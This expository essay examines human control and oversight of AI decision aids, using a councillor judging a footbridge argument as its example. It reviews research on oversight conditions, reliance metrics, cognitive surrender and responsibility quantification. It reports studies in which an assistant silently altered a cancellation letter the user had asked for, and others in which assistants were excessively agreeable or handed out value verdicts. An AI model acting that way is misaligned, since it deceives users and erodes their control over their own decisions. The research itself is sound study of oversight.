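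Another weakness is that a set-up can count as an involved interaction even when the software decides what to ask. Participants in the experiment by Xu and colleagues couldn't add a missing subtask, but the set-up still counts if two or more of the participants' answers could change the result.

### Five classes of failure

A set-up that seems well designed can still fail in use, so Chiodo and colleagues add a list of failures, ordered from purely technical to purely social.

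| Class of failure | Examples from the list | At the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine components | Biased or wrong outputs, unexpected inputs | The assistant misreads a scanned page of the inspection report |
| Process and workflow | Too little time or power to act | The verdict arrives two minutes before the vote |
| Human–machine interface | Incomplete or incomprehensible outputs | The screen shows "unsafe" but no threshold |
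| Human component | Fatigue, too much trust in the machine, lack of courage | The councillor has doubts but doesn't want to contradict the software |
| Exogenous circumstances | Unreasonable laws, outside pressure | The council's insurer expects members to follow the assistant |

The list grew out of ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022. The developers understood technical faults well, but several dismissed all other faults as "human error" that was not their responsibility.

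That phrase can explain little about the death of a pedestrian in March 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit her. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Nobody had programmed it to recognise people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it spent 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The driver had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and was looking down, allegedly at a phone. Chiodo and colleagues find failures of all five classes in this case, yet the driver alone bore the legal liability.

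Different set-ups tend to fail in different ways. A councillor who only approves or rejects the assistant's work may get bored and trust it too much. A councillor who picks one of three drafts has control only when choosing, so an unclear screen can seriously distort the decision. Long exchanges cause tiredness and confusion about who is supposed to do what, and the councillor may answer so many questions that they don't notice how little their answers affect the result.

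### Easier to explain, harder to attribute

The involved interactions that Chiodo and colleagues recommend make the software's workings easier to see, but they also make it harder to say who caused the result. Each question the assistant asks reveals something about what it is doing, so a long exchange breaks one large black box into several small ones and leaves a record. But the councillor's answer about tolerable risk affects which documents the assistant fetches, and those documents affect how the councillor answers the next question. After thirty rounds, someone reading a complete log may still be unable to tell which steps led to a wrong verdict. In trivial monitoring, the councillor's part is easy to describe because the councillor only starts the assistant and lets the result stand, but how the assistant reached that result remains obscure.

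Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. They argue for this without a proof or an experiment, and the trade-off may be less strict than they say. Someone with the log and a copy of the software could change one answer, run the software again and see whether the verdict changes. The rerun couldn't show how the councillor would have answered the later questions, though, so some of the difficulty would remain. The Uber case also suggests that a contribution that is easy to identify doesn't always deserve the blame.

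For involved interactions, they propose that courts borrow from British rulings on mesothelioma, a cancer that a single asbestos fibre can trigger. Some victims had worked for several employers, and nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. The courts held liable every employer that had materially increased the risk, sometimes in proportion to the time the victim had worked there. A court could treat the councillor, the council and the company that sold the assistant similarly.

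### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers came to the subject through autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted these weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", but nobody had worked out what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, because the human might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

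Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to good reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic person who sees every reason to go outside and help someone, but can't, fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapt both requirements to it.

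*Tracking* adapts the requirement of responsiveness. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they wouldn't believe it if it were false. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it relied on snow in the background. It wasn't tracking whether the animal was a wolf, because it would have labeled a husky in the snow as one.

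The councillor can test an assistant in the same way, by changing something relevant and seeing whether the verdict changes. Suppose the assistant didn't notice that the rival contractor stopped paying the engineer five years ago. It would have rejected the engineer's argument whether or not the payments had stopped, so it fails the test. The councillor can also test how the assistant handles values, by checking whether it would still recommend closure if the council cared much more about keeping schoolchildren off the main road.

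*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. This understanding can come before the act. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible for having decided to drink before driving.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition, understanding the system and accepting responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. In the footbridge example, the assistant's developers may know that it sometimes misses replies to objections, but assume that councillors check. The councillor may expect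 to answer to residents, but assume the assistant has read everything. Tracing then fails, even though the developers and the councillor together have the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility.

The tracking condition requires the system to track human reasons, but these can be anyone's, including those of designers or lawmakers. Suppose the company that sells the assistant decides, after careful thought, that a footbridge should close if its yearly chance of collapse exceeds one in a million. The assistant applies this rule, and a manager at the company understands the system and takes responsibility for it. Tracking and tracing can both hold even though the councillor who gives the verdict never chose the standard and may not know it exists. It is plausible that the councillor's reasons are the relevant ones, but that has to be settled before anyone applies the test.

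Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds the difficulty that reasons don't always favour a single option. The council may have good reasons to close the footbridge and good reasons to prop it up, but no common scale for comparing a small risk of collapse with a daily detour. An assistant that recommends closure has then chosen on some basis other than the council's reasons, such as the order in which it considered the options. The councillor may well think the recommendation came from careful weighing. Kozlovski argues that such cases are a problem for tracing as well as tracking.

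Even so, the two conditions, tracing and tracking, have been influential. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the medical literature, found no agreement on what such control requires, but 17 of the publications it covered mentioned tracing and 12 mentioned tracking.

### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask when a person supervises an AI system effectively. They take the main purpose of supervision to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions from what a person needs to avert a danger.

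- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would help.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do what the role requires.

On their account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. An effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the situation.

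A councillor whose objections go to a mailbox that nobody reads lacks causal power and has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. One who doesn't know that the assistant drops replies to objections lacks epistemic access. A councillor may lack self-control if the footbridge is the last item of a five-hour meeting. Some factors can weaken more than one of these conditions at once. Time pressure limits what people can find out and, in extreme cases, what they can do. If overriding the assistant requires a report, a councillor who expects to have trouble justifying the override may let a doubtful verdict pass.

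The conditions also seem to depend on one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than participants with one. They also felt less knowledgeable, but the study doesn't show that they knew less, since it concerns how people saw their own position. Intentions are harder for a designer to influence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work might help.

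The requirement of fitting intentions gives the wrong answer in some cases when used as a test of control. Suppose a councillor owns a café at the far end of the footbridge and wants the bridge open whatever state the beams are in. The councillor understands the evidence perfectly, overrules the assistant and gets the desired verdict. That is bad oversight, but the councillor is certainly in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise accept that, on their own account, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it.

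The opposite mistake is also possible. A careful councillor might check that closing the footbridge would endanger nobody, see no reason to intervene and approve the assistant's verdict without considering whether the engineer's argument is any good. This supervision reduces risk, but the verdict doesn't rest on the councillor's own reasons.

### Induced and ignorant acceptance

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, start from an ideal of delegation in which everything the machine does serves the person's goal in the way the person intended. The person also knows how relying on the machine affects their beliefs and perhaps their values. Under these conditions, the person keeps full responsibility for what the machine does. Real delegation falls short of this ideal, and they describe two ways in which people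 lose control.

In *induced acceptance*, people know that a system serves someone else's goals but have no good alternative. One example is a woman who uses a social network because all her friends do. The company has designed it to keep her looking at the screen, and she would be happier spending the time outside with her friends, but she would lose too much by leaving. A councillor is in a similar position if the council has bought an assistant that leans towards closure to protect its maker from lawsuits, and the agenda is too long for anyone to manage without it.

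In *ignorant acceptance*, people don't understand what the system does. A man on a dating app agrees to take part in an experiment without realising what it involves, and the app gives him the match it scored lowest. This is his first match to work out, because he was badly mistaken about who would suit him. The outcome was good for him, but he had no control over the app, since he would have turned the partner down if he had known how it chose her. Likewise, a councillor may not know that the assistant reads only the first twenty pages of any report. The verdict on the footbridge may still be correct, but the councillor didn't control how it was reached.

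Loi and Spielkamp insist on this even when the outcome is good, because public officials owe citizens an explanation. A councillor who trusts the assistant out of ignorance can honestly explain the vote and still give reasons that no reasonable resident should accept. They also imagine a company whose software quietly follows better principles than the ones the government ordered. The public would be better off, but it would live under a benign technocracy and no longer govern itself.

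The ideal is too demanding to serve as a test. Nobody is fully aware of how a human clerk's summary shapes their beliefs, so by this standard councils weren't in control even before they had computers. Loi and Spielkamp agree that the problem isn't specific to AI, but they don't say how far short of the ideal a person can fall before losing control. The dating example also has a weakness, because people sometimes reject things for bad reasons. A councillor who reads a sound report without knowing that a political rival commissioned it hasn't lost control, even if they would have thrown it away had they known.

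### Three councillors compared

The table applies the tests to an honest councillor with each of the three assistants.

| Test | Approves or rejects one verdict | Chooses among three drafts | Answers questions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real queries (Chiodo and colleagues) | None, so trivial monitoring | One, so an endpoint action | Several, so an involved interaction, if the answers can change the verdict |
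| Tracking (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Holds if the verdict would change with the relevant facts and reasons | Holds if the drafts and the choice would change with them | Easier to achieve, because the councillor can supply facts and reasons |
| Tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Holds if someone understands the assistant and their own responsibility for it | As for one verdict | As for one verdict |
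| Four conditions (Sterz and colleagues) | Can block a bad verdict, but may not know enough to recognise it | Can avoid a bad draft, but may know only what the drafts contain | Most power and information, but tiredness may weaken self-control |
| Delegation (Loi and Spielkamp) | Fails if the councillor has no real alternative to the assistant or doesn't understand it | Also fails if the councillor doesn't know what the drafts leave out | Also fails if the councillor doesn't know what the questions leave out |

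The count of real queries is the only test that depends mainly on the design. The other tests require knowing something about the people involved, or about how the assistant behaves when the facts change.

The tests differ most on the councillor who can only approve or reject. Chiodo and colleagues consider this the weakest set-up, although they accept that being able to stop a machine can be crucial for safety. Sterz and colleagues would sometimes consider it sufficient. For software that assesses university applicants, they suggest it might be enough if the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem. The difference comes from what they want the human to do. Being able to stop a machine can prevent harm, but it can't produce a verdict on an argument. Tracking could hold even if the councillor never operated the assistant. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated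 Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends primarily on how well a system's behaviour matches its controllers' reasons, and only secondarily on whether they cause it.

They also disagree about whose reasons matter. Loi and Spielkamp ask whether the machine tracks the reasons of the person using it. The assistant with the company's one-in-a-million rule could therefore fail their test but pass Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. Loi and Spielkamp's test suits argument evaluation better, because evaluators are supposed to reach the verdict for their own reasons.

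Answering questions throughout does best in every row where the set-up makes a difference, but it doesn't guarantee that the human is in control. None of the tests directly checks who chose the question. The assistant might spend an hour helping the councillor decide whether to close the footbridge when the councillor wanted to know whether the engineer was right.

### The right to the last word

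Giving a councillor the last word may not be enough to keep humans in control. Armed forces have used a similar rule, which requires an operator somewhere in the "kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* reports that critics find this rule far too loose, because operators often have little time and incomplete information, and tend to accept what the machine proposes.

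By itself, the right to the last word doesn't satisfy any of the tests. A right only to veto amounts to trivial monitoring. A right to write a different verdict allows a real query, but it too becomes trivial monitoring if the councillor adopts every suggestion. Neither right makes the assistant's verdict respond to the relevant reasons or gives anyone the understanding that tracing requires. The last word provides at most one of the four conditions for an effective overseer, causal power. People can also exercise it when they have no practical alternative to the assistant, or no idea how it works.

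An experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) shows that having the final say may give people little control. Participants managing a fictional investment decided to withdraw from it and told an AI assistant to write a cancellation letter. The researcher had scripted the assistant's replies. For 60 participants, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and didn't tell them about the change. They could send the letter, ask for changes or hold it back. Forty-five sent it as a suspension, seven sent a cancellation and eight sent nothing. On average, these 60 felt no more strongly that the assistant had tried to change their minds than participants whose assistant had done as they asked.

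Eleven of the 45 said afterwards they still wanted to cancel, and the other 34 said they now preferred to suspend the investment. Yang asked them only after they had sent the letter, so some may have noticed the change and agreed with it. Even among the participants who received the letter they had asked for, 43% ended up preferring suspension.

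## How users lose control while still making the final decision

A councillor can quietly lose control of a verdict, as some of Yang's participants lost control of their letter. The councillor may accept a fluent answer without forming a view, or read the assistant's verdict first and stay close to it. They may also let the assistant decide what the question is, or gradually lose the skill needed to check its work.

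### Accepting a fluent answer

Suppose the councillor pastes in the engineer's statement and asks whether it justifies closing the footbridge. Seconds later the assistant returns four tidy paragraphs that end in "yes". The councillor reads them, notices nothing odd and feels the matter is settled. People usually slow down and think when they feel some doubt or conflict, but here the councillor has an answer before any doubt has arisen.

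Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over a defined task, such as a sum, and keeps reasoning about the rest. Nave adds, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), that people who surrender don't realise they have handed over the decision.

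The answer's style contributes to this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that readers can mistake confident, personal prose for accuracy or expertise. A human engineer who hesitates, or says that timber isn't their field, gives the councillor a reason to check, but chatbots give fewer such signals.

People also seem to check less when the output looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in January 2026. Claude produced a document, program or similar output in 1,209 of them. Users in those conversations gave fuller instructions, but they were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. Some may have tested the result elsewhere, and accuracy may have mattered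 less for some tasks. Still, the largest drop was in pointing out missing context, and one missing argument can reverse the verdict on the footbridge.

A fluent answer can also discourage users from concluding that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, even when that conclusion is legitimate. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the experiments didn't test the effect of mostly correct advice.

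### Anchoring on a first verdict

Anchoring means starting from the first figure or opinion encountered and adjusting it too little. A councillor who sees "80% likely to be unsafe" before opening the inspection report will tend to use the report to adjust that figure up or down. A passage about beams in good condition then seems to call for only a small correction, when it might have been the starting point. Anchoring is harder to notice than surrender because the councillor does read the report and think about it.

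*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people may examine an assistant's reasoning less closely when its conclusion matches what they already believe. This matters in argument evaluation because a true conclusion can rest on a bad argument. A councillor who already thinks the footbridge is unsafe may never notice that the engineer was looking at the wrong drawings.

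A researcher can't tell whether an assistant has influenced someone's decision without knowing what that person would have thought on their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore assumes that people make their own prediction before they see the AI's. The researcher can then compare the final decisions with the best anyone could have made by combining both predictions.

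### Measuring reliance on twenty arguments

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask each person to judge a case, show them the AI's advice and let them judge again. Their two measures use only cases where exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at first:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right
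- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose the councillor judges whether each of twenty arguments supports its conclusion, reads the assistant's verdict and then judges again.

| Councillor's first judgement | Assistant's verdict | Arguments | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
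|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 20 | 13 | 7 |

RAIR is 4/6, or 67%, and RSR is 2/5, or 40%. The councillor ignored correct advice on two arguments, which is under-reliance, and gave up a correct judgement on three, which is over-reliance.

The councillor was right about 12 arguments alone and 13 with the assistant. A colleague who made the same first judgements but then always copied the assistant would also have got 13 right, with an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Someone who always knew which advice to follow would have got 18. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Neither the councillor nor the colleague meets this standard, because the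 assistant alone would also have got 13.

A cruder measure is the share of wrong advice that ended in a wrong verdict. Here that is five cases out of seven, or 71%, but in two of the five the councillor had been wrong from the start, so the assistant misled the councillor only three times. But leaving out cases of agreement can also miss an effect of the assistant, because a councillor whose verdict it confirms may stop thinking about the reasons. Both measures also need a correct answer to compare with, and nobody can supply one for how much risk is tolerable on a path that children use.

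Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using reviews chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. Among the 100 participants who saw the AI's advice without an explanation, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%. This means they kept their first answer about 70% of the time when they were wrong and the AI right, and about 72% of the time when they were right and the AI wrong. They seem to have stuck to their first answer in both cases, which suggests that they could hardly recognise wrong advice, although the researchers took the RSR as a sign that they could. Judging before seeing the advice therefore doesn't remove the risk of anchoring, since people can anchor on their own first answer. Advice with explanations raised RAIR to 39% without clearly changing RSR, but these participants didn't achieve complementarity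 either.

### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments, meaning they published their plans beforehand. Across 9,593 trials, 1,372 people attempted puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

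Participants with an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could consult it as much as they liked and could enter any answer. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. The table shows the share of puzzles participants solved. For the second experiment, the two right-hand columns cover only people who opened the chat at least twice.

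| Experiment and condition | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or reward | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2: no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3: reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Many people would have given those wrong answers without the advice, and Shaw and Nave didn't record participants' first judgements, so the 79.8% can't show how often the advice changed a right answer to a wrong one. The 14-point drop is better evidence of harm because it is measured against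 people who had no assistant.

Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't measurably less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right, so they couldn't use their confidence to detect bad advice. The answers they felt surer of were still somewhat more likely to be correct.

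A 30-second limit made people less accurate with or without the assistant. It didn't clearly change how often they followed wrong advice, which was about three times in four either way, but it made those who rejected the advice less likely to find the right answer. Across the experiments, people who opened the chat and got wrong advice rejected it and found the right answer about 20% of the time, but only 6% of the time under time pressure. A councillor who rightly distrusts the assistant two minutes before a vote may still be unable to find a better answer.

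In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But they still solved only 45.5% of puzzles when the advice was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no assistant. Rewards and feedback always came together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. If it was mainly the feedback, councillors will have trouble getting the same benefit, because they may wait years to learn whether a footbridge needed closing, or never find out.

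People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

Shaw and Nave count every acceptance of wrong advice as surrender. People accepted it in 73% of the trials in which they opened the chat and it gave a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave infer what people were thinking from their answers, so the figure includes people who worked through the explanation and found it convincing, and leaves out people who blindly copied a right answer. The puzzles also have a single right answer that a careful person can verify with a little arithmetic. The footbridge argument can't be checked that way, which probably makes errors harder to catch, though a councillor may know the footbridge and the engineer well. Shaw and Nave want further tests on moral judgement and everyday decisions. They also say that surrender "is not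 inherently irrational", because deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy.

### Letting the assistant set the question

When the councillor asks about the engineer, an assistant can shift the question to closing the footbridge just by offering to draft a recommendation. A councillor who accepts and starts editing the wording may never consider a temporary prop, because every later question is about how to close the footbridge. *Doom Researching* (2026) similarly warns that people who let AI decide what is worth knowing in research lose the ability to tell whether its judgement is any good.

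Yu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Defensible but Not Owned*, observed 52 undergraduates working with an assistant that took the lead. The students advised an imaginary city council on whether AI tutors should partly replace schoolteachers. The assistant took them through six stages, from orientation to reflection. It brought in the views of different stakeholders, drafted text without being asked and judged when a student's discussion was good enough to move on.

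Over 61 sessions, the students' arguments averaged 70 out of 100 for defensibility, while their ownership of the arguments averaged 28. In three quarters of the sessions, students produced a defensible argument but had low ownership of it. They pasted text about seven times per session on average, and 78% of the pasting happened in the fifth stage, when they wrote the final policy.

Yu and colleagues' ownership score measures behaviour, such as how far the student's text departs from the assistant's, rather than whether students felt the work was theirs. Because copying lowers the score, heavy pasting and low ownership are partly the same finding. A student who considered the assistant's draft carefully, agreed with every word and pasted it in would still score low. The screen layout also encouraged pasting, because in the fifth stage it showed a finished draft beside the student's editor.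 Nobody did the task without the assistant for comparison, so inexperience or lack of time may explain some of the result.

The timing of the pasting still matters for control. In the final stage, a student has to weigh the considerations and commit to a recommendation. Someone could frame the problem well and question every stakeholder, then submit the assistant's weighing of the stakeholders' answers. The session log would show plenty of human activity, but most of it would come before the recommendation.

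### Handing over value judgements

Experiments can't show how often people hand over judgements in ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for users delegating moral judgements to Claude, which could lead those users to adopt values that aren't their own.

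Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases, in which the user systematically handed over moral judgement. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Nearly all the people who handed over value judgements asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?" The assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without asking what the users wanted from a relationship. Users seldom objected. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for distortion got more approval than average. An assistant trained to please its users might therefore learn to give more verdicts.

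These figures measure the potential for users to lose control. Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a user's values had demonstrably changed, but they could detect this only if the user came back and said so. They did find users who regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, one of whom said "it wasn't me". They also point out that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and that whether it does harm depends largely on whether the resulting judgement fits the person's own values.

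When a user challenges a machine's verdict to see whether it holds up, the machine may agree only because it was challenged. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, roughly 6% of those sampled. People pushed back in 21% of the conversations about relationships and in about 15% of the others. Claude was excessively agreeable in 18% of conversations with pushback and in 9% of those without. Anthropic says that in conversations about relationships, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was excessively agreeable half as often as its predecessor.

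In the footbridge example, a councillor might similarly ask the assistant whether closing the bridge would be fair to the café owner at the far end. The assistant would have only one side's account, and the councillor couldn't use an inspection report to correct its answer.

### Losing the skill needed to check

If the councillor lets the assistant ask the critical questions for two years, they get less practice and become slower to notice that it never asked who pays the engineer. Because they notice fewer errors, the assistant seems more reliable, and they delegate more. Wharton Executive Education warns that people don't notice this loss of skill until they have to manage alone.

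The clearest evidence is a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, cited by Shaw and Nave, which suggests that doctors who use AI during colonoscopies can become worse at making diagnoses without it. An observational study can't rule out other causes, and spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from judging an argument.

Research on students involves tasks closer to argument. *Agentivism* (Yan and Gašević, 2026) reviews studies in which students with AI help wrote better essays but revised less on their own and learned no more about the subject. In one study of scientific inquiry, students who used ChatGPT found the work less demanding and reasoned less well. These results show people failing to gain a skill, so they don't prove that experienced evaluators lose one they already have. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that researchers who delegate their replies to critics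 may never learn to reason from criticism, but it doesn't test this.

*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. This is a correlation between self-reports, and the causation could run in either direction.

People can lose some skills without losing any power over their lives. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people with GPS who forget how to navigate by the stars. They see harm only when someone needs the lost skill to perceive the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Evaluating arguments is such a skill, and the councillor also needs it to supervise the assistant that now does this work.

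People who know the subject seem to keep more control. *Doom Researching* describes a study of graduate students in which the stronger performers started with more knowledge and used only selected parts of the AI's output, while the weaker ones accepted it as a substitute for their own understanding. The researchers studied in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) were suspicious even of output that looked well grounded, and some checked it against established facts and asked the tool for its reasoning. They were thinking aloud for the study, which may have made them more careful than usual.

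### When deference is justified

A councillor can't measure the decay in a beam by thinking about it, and has to rely on somebody. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if people can't detect any pattern in an AI system's errors, their most accurate policy is to always follow it if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never follow it otherwise. A high rate of acceptance therefore doesn't show that an evaluator has lost control. It also helps to ask whether acceptance varies with the quality of the advice, and whether the evaluator could say why the verdict holds.

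We can answer the first question with the reliance measures. Among the cases they count, RAIR + RSR − 1 is the rate at which someone accepts right advice minus the rate at which that person accepts wrong advice. For the councillor's twenty arguments this is 67% − 60%, or 7 points. It is zero for the copyist and less than 2 points for the participants who judged hotel reviews without explanations. Shaw and Nave's data include no first judgements, so they allow only a rougher comparison that also counts people who already knew the answer. In their third experiment the gap was about 8 points without rewards and feedback and about 35 points with them. People who accept almost all advice can evidently become more selective when they are given rewards and feedback.

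A gap of zero can still be acceptable for a narrow task. If the assistant has calculated loads correctly for hundreds of similar footbridges, the councillor may reasonably accept every figure. The record justifies this, so the councillor has to know about it and notice when a case falls outside it, such as a timber footbridge when the others were steel.

For the second question, *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) proposes that researchers should be able to reconstruct the reasoning and to justify and defend the claims it supports, a standard that also suits evaluators. Yan and Gašević's similar test for learning is whether someone can explain and adapt a result with less help than they had when producing it. A resident might ask the councillor, away from the screen, why the council didn't just prop the footbridge up. Repeating the assistant's summary will answer that only if the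 summary covered props. A councillor who understands the case can say that the decay is in the supports a prop would have to rest on.

A user who can explain a verdict well may still not control it, because people are good at finding reasons afterwards for conclusions they reached in some other way. A councillor who fluently defends closing the footbridge has lost control of the verdict if they would have defended keeping it open just as fluently had the assistant recommended that. A councillor can rely on a load calculation they couldn't redo and still keep control, provided they know why it deserves trust and what would change their mind. They can't justify relying on the assistant in the same way to decide how much risk children should run on their way to school, because no record of past accuracy could show that it tends to get that question right.

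## How responsibility shifts when a machine does part of the work

A councillor who relies on an assistant may have to answer for its mistakes, even if relying on it was reasonable. Suppose the colleague who relied on the assistant's "yes" cast the deciding vote. The council closes the footbridge, the café at the far end loses most of its customers, and six months later a survey finds that the beams were sound all along. Who is responsible for the café's losses depends on what "responsible" means.

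### Five kinds of responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, take four kinds of responsibility from philosophy and law: causal, role, moral and legal. The table adds a fifth, the feeling of being responsible, which can differ from the other four.

| Kind | Question | After the colleague copied the assistant |
|---|---|---|
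| Causal | Whose contribution made the verdict what it was? | Much of it has moved to the assistant and the people who built it |
| Role (the duty to answer) | Who has to explain the verdict to residents? | Still the colleague |
| Moral (blame) | Who deserves criticism? | Depends on whether the colleague could and should have checked |
| Legal (liability) | Who has to compensate the café owner, if anyone does? | Depends on the law, and may be the council |
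| Felt | Who feels that the verdict was theirs? | The colleague may feel it less than before |

One kind of responsibility can shift while the others stay the same. If the company that sells the assistant agrees to pay for losses from the assistant's errors, liability moves to the company, but the colleague still has to answer to the residents. If the company changes the label on the "accept" button to "I have decided", the colleague may feel more responsible without contributing more to the verdict.

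A mismatch between the duty to answer and causal responsibility is especially awkward, because people usually blame someone only for what they helped to cause. Douer and Meyer give three reasons why the two can differ. An organisation may give people a duty without the authority to carry it out, which is called a responsibility–authority double bind. This happens to a councillor if residents hold them to account for the verdict but council rules forbid departing from the assistant's recommendation. People may also have the authority but be unable to use it, for example because they can't see how the assistant reached its conclusion. Or they may have both the authority and the means, but seldom change the result because the machine is so much better at the task.

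### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model puts a number on causal responsibility. It uses *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

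*Conditional entropy*, H(Z | Y), is the uncertainty about Z that remains on average after someone learns Y. Let Z be the outcome of the joint work, and let "machine" stand for everything the machine observed, inferred and recommended. The person's causal responsibility is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | machine) / H(Z)

This is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known. It is 1 if the outcome doesn't depend on the machine, and 0 if the machine's part completely determines it.

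Suppose an assistant labels half of arguments "sound" and half "unsound". A councillor gives the final verdict and follows the label 80% of the time, whichever label it is. The councillor therefore calls half of the arguments sound, so the entropy of the verdicts, H(Z), is 1 bit. Once the label is known, the remaining entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. The councillor's score is 0.72 / 1 = 0.72.

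| How often the councillor follows the label | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | 1 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0 |

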